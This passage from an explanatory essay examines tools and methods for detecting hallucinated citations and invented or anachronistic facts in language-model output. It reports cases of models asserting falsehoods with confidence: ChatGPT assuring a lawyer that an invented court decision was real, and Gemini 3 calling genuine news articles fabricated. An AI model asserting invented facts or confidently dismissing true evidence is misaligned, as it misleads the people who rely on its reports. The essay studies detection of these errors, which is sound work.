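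That second set contains no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. In the first test, CiteTracer wrongly labeled 34 of 1,023 genuine references as hallucinated when it read them as BibTeX, a text format that marks each field. When it read nearly the same references from a PDF, it wrongly labeled 69 of 1,015. If 0.39 percent of references were invented, the rate estimated for arXiv, CiteTracer would raise about eight false alarms for every invented reference it caught, or 17 with PDFs.

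Other programs do worse, and their results vary a lot between tests. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their own program and GPTZero's on two sets of references. The first had 6,086 references, some altered on purpose, and the second had 3,356 collected from real manuscripts and scholarly records. Tong and colleagues also used the second set. Studies by Li and colleagues and by Badalova and Mayr both include the program Hallucinator.

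| Program | Test material | False references flagged | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | altered references, BibTeX | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| CiteTracer | altered references, PDF | 99.8% | 6.8% |
| Hallucinator | altered references, BibTeX | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| Hallucinator | altered references, PDF | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Hallucinator | three real documents | 87.9% | 39.4% |
| CiteAudit | altered references | 97.1% | 3.8% |
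| CiteAudit | real manuscripts and records | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPTZero | altered references | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| GPTZero | real manuscripts and records | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| CiteAnchor | real manuscripts and records | 80.9% | 1.9% |

Hallucinator's false alarm rate is 3 percent on clean BibTeX and 39 percent on three real documents. That difference is large enough to take seriously, even though the 39 percent figure is based on only 71 genuine references and the two studies may have used different versions of the program.

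Hallucinator also found far more of the false references in the real documents. Li and colleagues had changed only one field in each reference, often the year or the DOI, and the program mostly compares titles and authors. Fabricated references in real documents usually contain several errors. In the rejected conference submissions, CiteTracer found an average of 2.24 kinds of error per fabricated citation.

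Shi and colleagues consider their altered references realistic because GPTZero caught 72.4 percent of the false ones in both tests. But the share of genuine references it wrongly flagged rose from 17 to 47 percent, so the altered set is not a reliable measure of how often the program flags honest authors' references. The company's screening at ICLR flagged only about 1.3 percent of all citations, so it must have used different settings or a different version there.

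CiteAudit's precision, the share of its flags that were right, fell from 95 percent on the altered references to 75 percent on the real ones, mostly because false references made up 41 percent of the first test and only 14 percent of the second. Even with its original false-alarm rate, its precision would have fallen to about 80 percent. In real journals, where well under 1 percent of references are invented, precision would be much lower still.

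The results also depend on the language model the program uses. The original CiteAudit caught 95 percent of the false references. When Tong and colleagues reran it with other models, it caught 77 percent with a different commercial model and 48 percent with a smaller open one. Their own program, CiteAnchor, raised the fewest false alarms on the real references, 54 compared with 149 for the original CiteAudit, but it missed 89 false references, compared with 23 for CiteAudit.

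Before a program can check a reference, it has to extract fields such as the authors and title, but a PDF stores the positions of letters on a page rather than labeled fields. Li and colleagues found that a conventional parser extracted the authors correctly 85.6 percent of the time, which rose to 98.2 percent when a language model reread the text. Getting about one author list in seven wrong is a serious problem, because a wrong author list is also the best sign that a reference was invented.

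HalluCiteChecker, one of the five programs that Badalova and Mayr tested, searches local copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science, mathematics and physics, so it will probably find no record of a genuine history book. It flagged 18 of the 33 problematic references and 20 of the 71 sound ones. HalRef, a program designed for papers in the format of the computational linguistics conference ACL, flagged 53 of the 71 sound ones.

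A preprint and its later journal version often differ in year and venue, and sometimes in title. Databases also omit different fields. Tong and colleagues therefore treat a missing field as neutral and count only contradictions against a reference. When they removed the parts of their program that adapt to the type of source, its combined score for catching false references and avoiding false alarms fell by 8 points out of 100.

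The test by Li and colleagues counts a genuine reference as hallucinated if its year is off by one, a mistake people often make. Detecting such errors helps authors correct their reference lists, but a program that finds all of them may still be unable to detect invented works.

Li and colleagues, Badalova and Mayr, and the people who sell these programs agree that someone must check each flag by hand. The programs are most useful to authors before submission, since an author can resolve a false alarm in a minute by opening the cited paper.

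### Does one false reference discredit a paper?

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his 2021 preprints, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the problem, and the dental journal corrected the reference in March.

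The paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate dental practices' carbon emissions. Co-author Brett Duane told *Nature* that a language model had suggested the reference, that it had slipped in during drafting, and that it did not affect the conclusions. Cabanac, who takes a stricter view, compares papers with hallucinated citations to a plane with nonexistent bolts and thinks they do not belong in the literature. He says that once someone finds such a paper, the publisher should promptly issue a warning and decide whether to correct or retract it.

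The argument for strictness is that a reference implies the author has looked at the source. An author who cites a nonexistent work cannot have done so, and may have been just as careless with the data. Chris Graf, who oversees research integrity at Springer Nature, says that invented references more often than not reflect broader problems with a paper. But he also describes authors who could document that a translation tool had caused the error and that the rest of the paper was sound. Springer Nature corrects such papers.

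Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, think that whether an invented reference is misconduct depends on its role in the paper. In a literature review or citation study, the references are the data, so the two researchers consider an invented reference that supports the findings to be data fabrication and therefore misconduct. An invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory study does not affect the measurements, though Hosseini thinks the journal must still publish a correction.

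In Zhao and colleagues' audit, manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted, although moderators don't systematically check reference lists. Invented references therefore tend to occur in papers with other weaknesses. But most of the increase in such references since 2022 comes from papers where only a small share of the references is unmatched.

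Hosseini and Resnik's distinction seems the most sensible to me. One confirmed invented reference is a good reason to check every other reference in the paper and any claim that depends on the invented one, but it is much weaker evidence that the experiments are false.

Journals and conferences have chosen different penalties. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references and does not allow their authors to resubmit. Springer Nature withdraws any submission with an invented reference. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the error doesn't affect the conclusions, and Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor problems. The large AI conference ICML and the security conference ACM CCS announced policies for 2026 similar to ICLR's. ACL found citations to nonexistent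 works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

arXiv's policy of 2026 is directed at people as well as papers. Researchers who use hallucinated references now face a ban from the site, according to a *Nature* news article that Badalova and Mayr cite. The policy responds to a real gap, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references had been getting past arXiv's moderators. Li and colleagues, however, warn that a reference error is not evidence of intentional misconduct and that a wrong verdict can damage an author's reputation.

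A ban is also much harder to undo than the deletion of a Wikipedia article, so arXiv needs better evidence than a program's flag. Zhao and colleagues' figures for August 2025 imply that arXiv receives about 860,000 references a month. Under good conditions, CiteTracer wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of genuine references. At that rate, screening every reference would flag about 28,000 genuine ones a month along with about 3,400 fabricated ones, and someone would have to separate them by hand.

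## Outdated facts, and whether models can detect anachronisms

Reference checkers flag a detail when no record matches it, but an outdated detail did match a record once. If a text dated last month names a minister who left office a year ago, the model that wrote it probably recalled the name from its training data rather than inventing it. If nobody of that name ever held the office, the model had no such fact to recall and is much more likely to have invented the detail. This evidence applies only to the name, because an invented text can still mention a real former minister.

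### A test with three dates

A checker can separate stale details from invented ones in three steps:

1. Find the period in which the detail was true. If there is none, the detail is probably an invention, a mix-up or a learned misconception.
2. Compare that period with the date the text claims. A detail is too old if its period ended before that date, and too new if its period began afterward.
3. Compare both with the model's training cutoff. If a detail is too old and stopped being true after the cutoff, the training data could not record the change, so stale knowledge fully explains the error. If it stopped being true well before the cutoff, the data probably did record the change, and stale knowledge is a weaker explanation. If it became true only after the cutoff, the model cannot have recalled it, so it came from a search tool, a person or a guess.

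Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, call a date "transitional" if it falls partly inside and partly outside the period when a fact is true. Joe Biden was president of the United States until 20 January 2025, so calling him president in a text dated only "2025" isn't necessarily wrong.

Suppose instead that a briefing dated March 2025 calls Biden the president. *Re-Search* (2026), a paper on how models come up with research ideas, gives a stated cutoff of June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biden was still in office in June 2024, so stale knowledge is enough to explain the error if GPT-OSS-120B wrote the briefing. It is a poor explanation if Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, because that model's data should include months of news about Biden's successor, and a reader might ask whether someone had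 reused an older briefing.

If a briefing dated March 2015 calls Biden president, the title is too recent for the date, and no training cutoff can explain the error. Biden was vice president at the time, so someone may have confused the two offices or added his later title. If the briefing instead calls Hillary Clinton president, which she never was, there is a serious possibility that the detail was invented.

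The same test works for institutions that change their names. The audit agency of the US Congress was called the General Accounting Office until July 2004, when it became the Government Accountability Office.

| Name in the text | Date of the text | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office | 2015 | too old | habit, or old documents in the training data |
| Government Accountability Office | 1998 | too new | a later writer or catalog used the current name |
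| Government Accounting Office | any | never true | a blend of the two real names |

Current models have training data from long after 2004, so a training cutoff doesn't explain the first row. But the same data also include decades of documents with the old name. The last row shows how the test can mislead, because people often wrote that name before language models existed, even though it was never correct. A detail that was never true is better evidence of invention if it does not closely resemble a true one.

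### Why cutoffs are blurred

A model's knowledge tapers off over months, and at different times for different subjects, but the third step assumes that it stops on a known day.

Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is how far the model's knowledge of a particular resource extends. In their example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. They tested models on dated versions of the same resources and found that the two cutoffs often differed drastically. One cause is that new releases of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training, contain a lot of old text. Another is that the software for removing duplicates from training data misses some, so old versions of a page can remain alongside the latest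 one.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is close to the second drop but does not indicate the first drop.

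Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before both the date its developer states and the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but its answers got worse only after September 2023, and OpenAI's stated cutoff is in mid-2024. All three GPT-OSS-120B dates are before January 2025, so they don't affect the Biden example. The test would give no clear answer for an official who left office in early 2024, because that is after the measured drop but before the stated cutoff.

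Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tracked the decline with 9,000 multiple-choice finance questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and ends at a low level. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy reached the low level only in June, a month before its release. Claude Haiku 5.5 also reached the low level in June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as its cutoff, but its decline had begun in October 2025. The month also varied by subject. It was March for questions about market movements and August for questions about economic policy. The study covers only finance, and accuracy may decline differently in other subjects.

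The release date is a firmer limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls it a strict upper bound on the cutoff because developers rarely change a model's weights after release, although search tools and later instructions can add newer information. A checker should therefore replace the single cutoff with a window from the start of the decline to the release date. The training data probably recorded a change that happened before the window, and could not have recorded one that happened after it. If a fact changed inside the window, the cutoff can't show whether the error is stale knowledge.

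### Facts attached to the wrong date

A model may also attach a fact to the wrong year even when it has learned the fact and its dates. Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured this with TimeStress, a set of 2,003 popular facts that were each true for a known period. For example, they compared the probability a model gives to "Barack Obama" after the question "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" with the probability it gives after the same question about 1998. The model is correct if the answer is more probable with the correct year. They tested 18 models, using dates given as years, months and exact days.

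The five most robust models won between 72 and 83 percent of their comparisons on average. The best of the 18 won every comparison for only 6 percent of the facts. This standard is strict because each fact comes with about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, which makes a few hundred comparisons, and a single loss counts as failure. If losses were independent, a model with a 99 percent chance of winning each of 270 comparisons would win them all for only about 7 percent of facts. So the 6 percent figure doesn't mean that models give a wrong date for the other 94 percent when asked.

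Some errors were far off, even for facts where a model won at least 95 percent of its comparisons. Of the wrong dates that still beat a correct one, 9 percent missed the midpoint of the correct period by at least three times the period's length. For Obama's eight-year presidency, that would mean 1989 or earlier, or 2037 or later. A person who knew when Obama was president would not make this mistake. Models that got the years right also did not reliably get the months and days right.

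These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. The distant errors still matter for the three-date test, because these models misplaced well-learned facts by 50 years as well as by one. The size of the gap therefore doesn't reliably show whether a detail was invented or is a true fact put at the wrong date. Checking whether the detail was ever true is a better way to tell.

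### How well models spot anachronisms

A model that gets dates wrong in its own writing may still notice wrong dates in text it is given. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4.1 lists of statements such as "Barack Obama used generative AI while president" and having it label each one possible or not possible. Each activity had a single cutoff, the first year anyone could have done it. The study excluded presidents who served between a technology's invention and its first use in the White House, because either answer would be defensible.

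They report accuracy between 95.0 and 99.8 percent. The lower figure is doubtful because all their results for lists of ten statements are identical to results in their table for a different test, which looks like a copying error. Lists of six and twenty statements gave 98.2 to 99.8 percent.

Several of the errors concerned technology that was still new. GPT-4.1 said that Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, presidents from 1849 to 1853, could not have appeared in a photograph, although photography was practical by the 1840s. The instructions had even listed a photograph of James Polk, Taylor's predecessor, as possible. The model also ruled out railroad travel for William Henry Harrison in 1841. It accepted a photograph of John Quincy Adams as president, though Adams left office ten years before practical photography, and it accepted generative AI for Obama and George W. Bush. (Adams did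 sit for a photograph in 1843, which might explain that error.)

GPT-4.1 was probably right in one answer that the researchers marked wrong. It said that Ulysses Grant could not have used the White House telephone. By the researchers' own account, the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after Grant left office.

A harder version asked whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time. They were if

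$$\text{latest birth year} \;\leq\; \text{earliest death year}$$

The comparison is simple, but the model has to recall up to eight dates and find the right two. The results below come from lists in which every item had the same correct answer. The lists had 20 items for the first row and six for the others.

| Question | Impossible items rejected | Possible items rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
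| One president and one technology | 98.2% | 1.8% | 55 |
| Two presidents alive together | 94.4% | 13.4% | 7 |
| Three presidents alive together | 92.9% | 20.3% | 4.6 |
| Four presidents alive together | 95.5% | 37.6% | 2.5 |

GPT-4.1 caught nearly all the groups of presidents who had never all been alive at the same time, even groups of four, but it also rejected more than a third of the groups who had been. When the lists mixed possible and impossible groups of four, the ratio of the detection rate to the false rejection rate was slightly better, at almost 4. On the scale that European forensic institutes use, the evidence drops from moderate to weak, which a high detection rate alone would not show.

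The model also confused what was possible with what was likely. Asked about Rutherford Hayes and Dwight Eisenhower, it first answered that they could not have met, then noted that their lives overlapped from 1890 to 1893 and concluded that a meeting was chronologically possible but implausible. That conclusion is right, since Eisenhower was a toddler at the time, but a program that read only the first word of the answer would have recorded that they could not have met.

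GPT-4.1 is now an old model. When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked models to put presidents in chronological order, GPT-4.1 never got a list of 30 or more entirely right. GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list correctly, including the full list of 43. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not repeat the anachronism test with these models, but it requires the same comparison of dates, so these models would probably reject far fewer possible groups.

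### When the checker is out of date

More reasoning does not help a checker that lacks the relevant facts. On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025, but it did not accept the date, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). He showed it news articles and images from that year. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Gemini 3 called them fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's pretraining data went only through 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date.

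The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which Gemini 3 was helping edit a newsletter about AI. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, gave the correct date of 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 treated that date as an imagined future and treated GPT-5, available since August, as nonexistent.

Experiments on smaller models suggest why stating the date may not be enough. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models sentence openings such as "In 2030 there" and checked whether they continued with a past verb or with a present or future one. They took the model's implied current year to be the year at which the past tense stopped being more probable. Across 13 models without further training, this year differed from the true end of the training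 data by about ten months on average. When a system prompt gave a different year, the models stated that year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to match in only 1.7 percent. This shows that a model can repeat the date it is given without adjusting to it, though nobody has shown that this caused Gemini 3's behavior.

A model used as a checker therefore also has to account for its own training cutoff. It can safely reject a letter from Einstein dated 1960, because its training data covers his death in 1955, but it should answer "unknown" rather than reject a report published last month. Without this rule, false alarms will fall mostly on the newest references. Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, has a stated cutoff of January 2025, so without a search tool it has no record of a paper from this year, genuine or not.

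### Writing without anachronisms

When models write as if in the past, they have the reverse problem of keeping later knowledge out. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, most often dated the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty example passages instead of one did not improve the results.

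Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of texts, worked better. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini produced text that the dating model could hardly distinguish from genuine period writing.

Human readers were harder to fool. In a separate test, experts saw four answers to the same question, three from models and one from a real book, and had to pick the one from the book. They chose the book's answer 56 percent of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's answer 30 percent and GPT-4o's answer 10 percent. Judging a passage on its own was much harder. Three experts agreed on whether an answer was plausible for 1914 in only 79 percent of cases, and they often had to look things up first.

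Another approach is to train a model only on old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens also tested GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the period's style well but wrote less coherently. They call this the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism, but the guarantee covers only anachronisms from after 1914. The model could still put a phrase from 1910 into a letter dated 1885.

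In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Talkie-1930, which was trained only on text written before 1930, sounded 12.6 years too modern on average. The researchers suspect this is because more of its training text came from the later decades.

Recent general models do well on the factual questions in *Chronologic*, some of which are traps. In one, the model must give the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. Such antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information". GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 out of 100 on the group of questions that includes these traps.

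Writing a passage that fits a particular time and author is still harder. On a scale where authentic passages average 90, GPT-5.6 scored highest with 71.7, up from 26.0 for GPT-4o two years earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. It usually matches a period's style to within four years but tends to exaggerate, for example by having characters say "thee" and "thou" where real novels of the time would not.

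### What this means for self-checking

Models are better at judging such passages than at writing them. For *Chronologic*, researchers asked models to choose between the authentic text and each of their own answers that had scored below half marks. The reasoning models chose the authentic text 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Research from 2024, by contrast, had found that models write better than they understand. Either imitations of the past are unusually easy to criticize, or training models to reason has improved their judgment more than their writing.

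Models can sometimes identify what gives a fabricated passage away. Claude Opus 5 correctly classified a sentence about sleeves, supposedly from an 1870s ladies' magazine, as the work of a language model. Its explanation was that the sentence had no single telltale anachronism but spent three clauses on a sleeve without naming a fabric or a type of sleeve. A real fashion column would have named them because readers needed to know what to ask for. Models' explanations do not always reflect how they reached a verdict, but this one describes a real difference that checking details against a list of dates would miss.

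This is a good reason to have a model review its own draft. It does not show that a model can detect its own invented facts, because the model in the experiment was given the authentic text. Someone who suspects a citation usually has only the citation, and would not need to ask the model if they had the real record.

Period style is also a pattern found in thousands of texts, so a model can learn it well enough to notice when a passage departs from it. Page numbers follow no such pattern, and a model that did not learn the right page in training still lacks that information when it checks a citation it wrote. This may be why ChatGPT assured Steven Schwartz that the invented "Varghese" decision was real.

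Self-checking should work best when an error conflicts with something the model has learned thoroughly. For example, a current model could probably notice that "Varghese" quotes a case older than the treaty it supposedly explains, since both dates appear in many sources. The model would be much less likely to notice that the opinion's docket number belongs to a different case.

Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor test of its answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own answers on 38 tasks, including identifying anachronisms. The models' stated confidence was too high, and their ratings of how much effort a task had taken usually predicted mistakes better. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman recommend having the model list and compare the relevant dates before it answers, which also gives the user specific dates to check.

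## Checking whether a model contradicts itself

In a self-consistency check, a checker asks the model the original question again in a new conversation and compares the answers, instead of asking the model whether it is sure. The check assumes that a model gives the same answer every time if it has learned a fact, and different answers if it has to invent one.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the assumption with two unfinished sentences. A model should nearly always complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but it should complete "John Smith is a" with varying professions. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai fit the second case. The check needs no database or access to the model's internals, so anyone with a chat window can try it.

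Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, tested the assumption on an old GPT-3 model with about 2,000 questions. They recorded the model's first answer, then asked again with the start of the answer already filled in, using a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". True answers stayed the same 83 to 90 percent of the time, while false ones did so 33 to 48 percent of the time. Whether the phrase expressed doubt or certainty made little difference. On questions that needed a number as the answer, most false answers changed.

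False answers changed about four to six times as often as true ones, so on the European forensic scale a change counts as weak support for the answer being false. An unchanged answer was even weaker evidence, since it only about halved the odds that the answer was false.

### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal and colleagues applied the idea to references in 2023. They borrowed it from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Their check has three steps:

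1. Give the model only the title of a work and ask who wrote it, in three separate sessions.
2. Have the same model compare the answers in pairs and estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how far the lists of authors overlap.
3. Average the estimates. A low average suggests that the work is invented.

When asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model listed Mark Braverman and three coauthors in one answer, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. The two lists have no names in common. When asked directly whether the paper existed, the model answered yes.

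Agrawal and colleagues compared the question about authors, which they call indirect, with direct questions about whether the work exists. They worded the direct question in three ways, asked each version ten times and calculated the share of "yes" answers.

The researchers drew 200 topics from a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models for five existing titles per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They searched the web for each exact title to classify it as real or invented. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 had invented 46.8 percent of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6 percent, and the other four models between 66 and 77 percent.

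The usual score for such checks is the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random fabricated item as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On GPT-4's titles, the indirect question (0.878) and the best direct question (0.887) worked about equally well. The indirect question was better on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and neither worked well on the two smaller Llama models. Combining both kinds of question gave the highest score on every model. These models are long out of date, and the results matter now mainly as the first evidence that a model's answers could be used to detect its invented references.

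GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions it attributed the book to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Because the answers agreed, the check did not flag the book as invented. For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

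In both cases the title contains the name of a famous book, which the model strongly associates with its authors, so its answers are consistent whether or not the longer title exists. Arguably, GPT-4 garbled a real reference here instead of inventing one, and Agrawal and colleagues admit that titles which extend a real title are hard to classify. But many of the invented titles they examined combined existing ones, so the problem may extend beyond textbooks. The nonexistent article on single-session interventions credited to Schleider, Abel and Weisz might pass the same check, since the three have published together.

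The check can also make a genuine reference look fabricated. A model may have learned that a paper exists without learning who wrote it, and its answers about authorship then vary.

### Testing a passage sentence by sentence

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, works on any passage. The software has the model write 20 more passages from the same instruction, with more randomness than the first. It then takes each sentence of the original and asks a language model whether each of the 20 samples supports it. The sentence's score is

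$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $x_n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. A sentence that 15 of 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues also tried four other ways to compare a sentence with the samples. One, which uses a smaller program trained to recognize contradictions, did almost as well. The simplest counts how often each word appears across the passages and judges a sentence by its rarest word, since a name or year that appears in only one or two passages is probably wrong.

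For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators labeled the 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73 percent of them. The score, out of 100, combines the share of flags that are right with the share of false sentences the method catches. Flagging at random would score 73, the same as the percentage of false sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with at most 87.5 for judging sentences by the probabilities GPT-3 had given its own words.

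Some passages were entirely false, which made the task easier. Readers more often have to find a few fabricated details in a mostly accurate text. When the researchers excluded the entirely false passages and looked only for sentences with major errors, the score was 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

The method is also slow. Checking a passage takes 20 extra passages and, at an average of eight sentences per passage, about 160 comparisons. Four samples did nearly as well as 20 at ranking whole passages by accuracy. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-consistency methods often take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer. Gao and colleagues made the sampling up to three times faster by reusing the computation for the opening words, which sampled answers tend to share.

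### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. A simple text comparison would count "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

First the software samples ten answers to a question. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. Finally it computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

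$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. When the model's probabilities are not available, we can estimate $p_c$ as the share of sampled answers in group $c$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose ten answers fall into four groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$SE = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28$$

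The values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

The grouping can go wrong with dates. When some samples from a model gave 1998 as the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service and others gave 1 October 1998, the software treated these as two different answers and flagged a confabulation, because the full date implies the year but not the reverse. Anyone using the method to check dates first has to decide how precise an answer must be.

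Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology and school mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. The scoring treated every wrong answer as a target, including consistent errors that the method was not designed to find, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the scores as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

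The researchers adapted semantic entropy to longer texts, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. A program split each biography into separate claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy separated the true claims from the false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

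### Answers that are wrong every time

All three methods measure agreement, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques detect consistency and not correctness. Looking for contradictions inside a single text has a similar limit. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that many false statements contradict nothing else in the text.

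How much this matters depends on how often models repeat their fabrications. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Alignment Paradox* using five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested each model in a base version, which had only gone through pretraining, and a version that had also gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both versions answered 22,267 questions about people, works, places and general trivia.

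For each answer, the researchers computed the average probability the model gave its tokens, and called the answer confident if this average was at least 95 percent. The base versions each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers. The post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were false. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper's counts disagree. Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in others.

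Huang and colleagues then took the questions that the models had answered confidently but wrongly and asked each one ten more times, with some randomness in the sampling. The post-trained Mistral-7B repeated the same false answer in 68 percent of cases and Qwen3-8B in 72 percent. The correct answer appeared in at most about 7 percent of the new samples.

One test used 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers each from Mistral and Qwen. Self-consistency over ten samples distinguished the errors from the correct answers barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen.

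The repeated errors explain only part of this result. About 32 percent of Mistral's confident errors did change on resampling, which would be a useful signal if correct answers never changed. But if the check recorded only whether an answer changed, an AUROC of 0.535 would mean that about 25 percent of the correct answers changed too. This rough calculation suggests that a change in a confident answer was very weak evidence that the answer was false.

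Some numbers in the table with these AUROC values must be wrong, because it also shows self-consistency as almost perfect on two other measures, which is impossible if the AUROC is near 0.5. The low AUROC values fit the rest of the study better. In a separate test on a Llama model, comparing ten samples removed only 6.8 percent of the confident errors. Asking the model to review its own answer removed 4.9 percent and spoiled nearly a fifth of the correct answers.

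Final-layer entropy did better on the same 1,000 answers per model, with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. This measure uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen. If the first choice has 96 percent, the entropy depends on whether the other 4 percent belongs to one token or is spread over hundreds. A reader who has only the text cannot compute it without those probabilities.

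The answer's own probability did nearly as well, at 0.661 and 0.723. This suggests that small differences in confidence carry some information, but that ten samples are too few to reveal them. An answer with a 97 percent chance of being generated appears in all ten samples 74 percent of the time, and one with a 99 percent chance does so 90 percent of the time, so the two usually look identical.

### How post-training stabilizes errors

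Huang and colleagues traced the increase through the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from every stage of training. The base model gave 63 confident wrong answers. The count rose to 258 after the model learned to imitate example answers, 621 after training on people's preferences, and 852 after training on tasks with checkable solutions.

They attribute much of the growth to the second of these steps. In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same question and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The standard method minimizes

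$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far training has widened the gap between the two answers, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. However large the gap already is, widening it still lowers $L$, so nothing in the formula tells training to stop. If the two answers concern a fact the model never learned, training can still make it nearly certain of one of them.

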